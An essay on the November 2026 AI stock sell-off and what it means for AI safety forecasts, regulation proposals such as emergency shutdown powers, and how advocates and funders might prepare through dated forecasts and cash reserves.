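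Public fear had also begun to affect share prices. *Patience on AI* (Patience, 2026) described this happening over two weeks in September, when Jacob Croxon's resignation from Anthropic drew reactions from lawmakers in the United States and Britain, and politicians on three continents proposed "kill switches" for AI.

The day after Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November midterms, Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic representative from Arizona, called for the party to put a pause in advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence at the top of its first-day agenda, according to 格隆汇's *超级AI禁令吓崩全球科技，一场选举打翻AI牛市* (2026), a Chinese report on the sell-off. NPR reported in *Fears of an AI crackdown after midterms spark $2 trillion rout* (2026) that shares rose that Wednesday because the result was clear, and that the sell-off began only on Thursday.

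Ellen expected a crash to weaken the companies and make regulation possible, but in November the prospect of regulation helped cause the crash. Leicht had allowed for this in *Bubble Politics*, which describes AI investments as unusually dependent on political support.

After the sell-off, politicians still proposed the kind of rules that Ellen thought a crash would make harder to pass. Two weeks later, a report commissioned by California's governor, Gavin Newsom, proposed that the state should be able to order emergency shutdowns and to "cap" recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system trains a more powerful successor without human help. Hashim and colleagues report that the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, promised to start work on the recommendations in January. In Congress, the revised FRONTIER Act added recursive self-improvement to its list of catastrophic risks.

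Todd and Leicht feared a crash that made AI look like a failure, so the November 2026 sell-off doesn't quite test their prediction. Investors were selling partly because politicians took AI so seriously, and METR's findings at Anthropic had just made many people more afraid of AI. A sell-off caused by disappointing models could still have the effect Todd and Leicht predicted. None of these proposals had become law by the time Hashim and colleagues wrote. Some people in AI safety had already given up on legislation because they thought dangerous AI would arrive before Congress could act, not because of the crash.

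Donald Trump blamed the election result for the market's losses and told Americans that the Democrats had shrunk their retirement accounts. If voters accept this, they may blame politicians who support AI regulation whenever the stock market falls. Advocates of regulation would then face an objection unrelated to whether their forecasts were right.

### Would believers admit a mistake?

Yarrow Bouchard, the critic who wants effective altruists to treat a crash as evidence against near-term AGI, also wants them to examine how they came to believe in it. After FTX collapsed, many of them asked what they had missed about Bankman-Fried. Bouchard hopes for the same honesty about AGI, preferably before a crash. One excuse Bouchard expects is that AI was on course but safety measures held it back.

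The strongest reply is that work on AI safety never required certainty. One commenter thought a 10 percent chance of transformative AI within a decade would justify the few hundred people and few hundred million dollars a year that effective altruists devote to it. If a program is worth funding at any probability above 5 percent, it is still worth funding when the estimate falls from 40 to 20 percent. Another commenter pointed out that researchers in Oxford took AI risk seriously in 2014, long before most of them expected AGI soon.

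But a small chance of a huge benefit isn't enough to justify the work if it can also do harm. A third commenter noted that money for AI safety could have gone toward preventing nuclear war, and that some proposals made in the name of safety, such as racing China or sabotaging other countries' AI projects, might increase the danger. Even a well-argued pause would do harm if the AI it stopped would have helped medicine and never become dangerous. These objections apply to particular projects rather than to the whole field, and a crash would do little to settle them.

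Bouchard also asks how to tell whether a forecaster who keeps postponing a date is adjusting reasonably or repeating a mistake. One rough guide is to compare how far the forecast moves with how much time has passed. A date that moves back a year every year never gets closer, but one that moves back three months every year does, even though the forecaster is always a little too early.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted in March 2025 that AI would write 90 percent of computer code within six months. Bouchard reasonably cites this as a failure, and criticizes Amodei for later claiming success because the prediction had come true for some teams. But by October 2026, AI wrote most of Google's production code. Amodei was too confident and wrong about the date, but right about the direction. Bouchard also complained in December 2025 that the *AI 2027* scenario had slipped to 2029. Less than a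 year later, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, again thought that AI would probably automate AI research in 2027. If that doesn't happen by the end of 2027, his critics will have a much stronger case.

### What to settle before a crash

People who wait until a crash to decide what it means will be tempted to choose the answer that suits them. They can partly avoid this by writing down forecasts now, with probabilities, dates, and separate estimates for a crash in which AI keeps improving and one in which it stalls. This meets Bouchard's demand for honesty without the problem Leicht saw in public hedging, because the forecasts can stay private until they are needed. Giving a colleague a dated copy is enough to prevent later editing.

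Each forecast should name the signs that would change a plan. For several of the decisions on leogao's list, an organization might write:

| Decision | Shares crash but AI keeps improving for a year | Shares crash and AI stops improving for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent projects or training newcomers | No change | Move money toward training and basic theory |
| A funder's yearly spending | Maintain it from reserves | Spread the money over more years |
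| Research on language models | No change | Do more work that would apply to other kinds of AI |
| Advice to politicians | Repeat the forecast with new test results | Say which forecast was wrong, and by how much |

Cash reserves are useful in both cases. An organization can estimate how much it needs like this:

reserve in months of spending = share of budget from one funder × size of the cut × length of the cut in months

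A group that gets 80 percent of its budget from one funder, and wants to survive a 50 percent cut in that funding for two years, needs about ten months of spending in reserve (0.8 × 0.5 × 24 months). It should keep the reserve in cash or short-term government bonds, since AI shares would fall at the same time as the funder's wealth.

Funders can protect their grantees from a crash cheaply. A funder that spends 5 percent of its money each year could cover two years of grants by moving a tenth of its portfolio from AI shares into bonds. If AI shares then soared, it would miss about a tenth of the gain. Anthropic employees can't move most of their shares into bonds before the spring, so charities should treat the donations they have promised as uncertain until then.

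Advocates also need to prepare their public arguments. In November 2026 the AI researcher Paul Christiano estimated that superintelligence had about a one-in-three chance of arriving within a year. Even if that estimate is sound, there is about a two-in-three chance that superintelligence will not have arrived by November 2027, and many people will remember only that someone predicted it. Advocates who quote such estimates should say just as clearly what they would recommend if superintelligence does not arrive in that time.

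They can also favor rules that don't depend on a date. A law that requires safety tests once a model reaches a dangerous level of ability places no burden on an industry whose models never get there. Similarly, California would have no reason to use its proposed shutdown power if AI stalled, but would already have that power if AI advanced after a crash. A legislator could vote for either one while expecting superintelligence in 2028, in 2050 or not at all.
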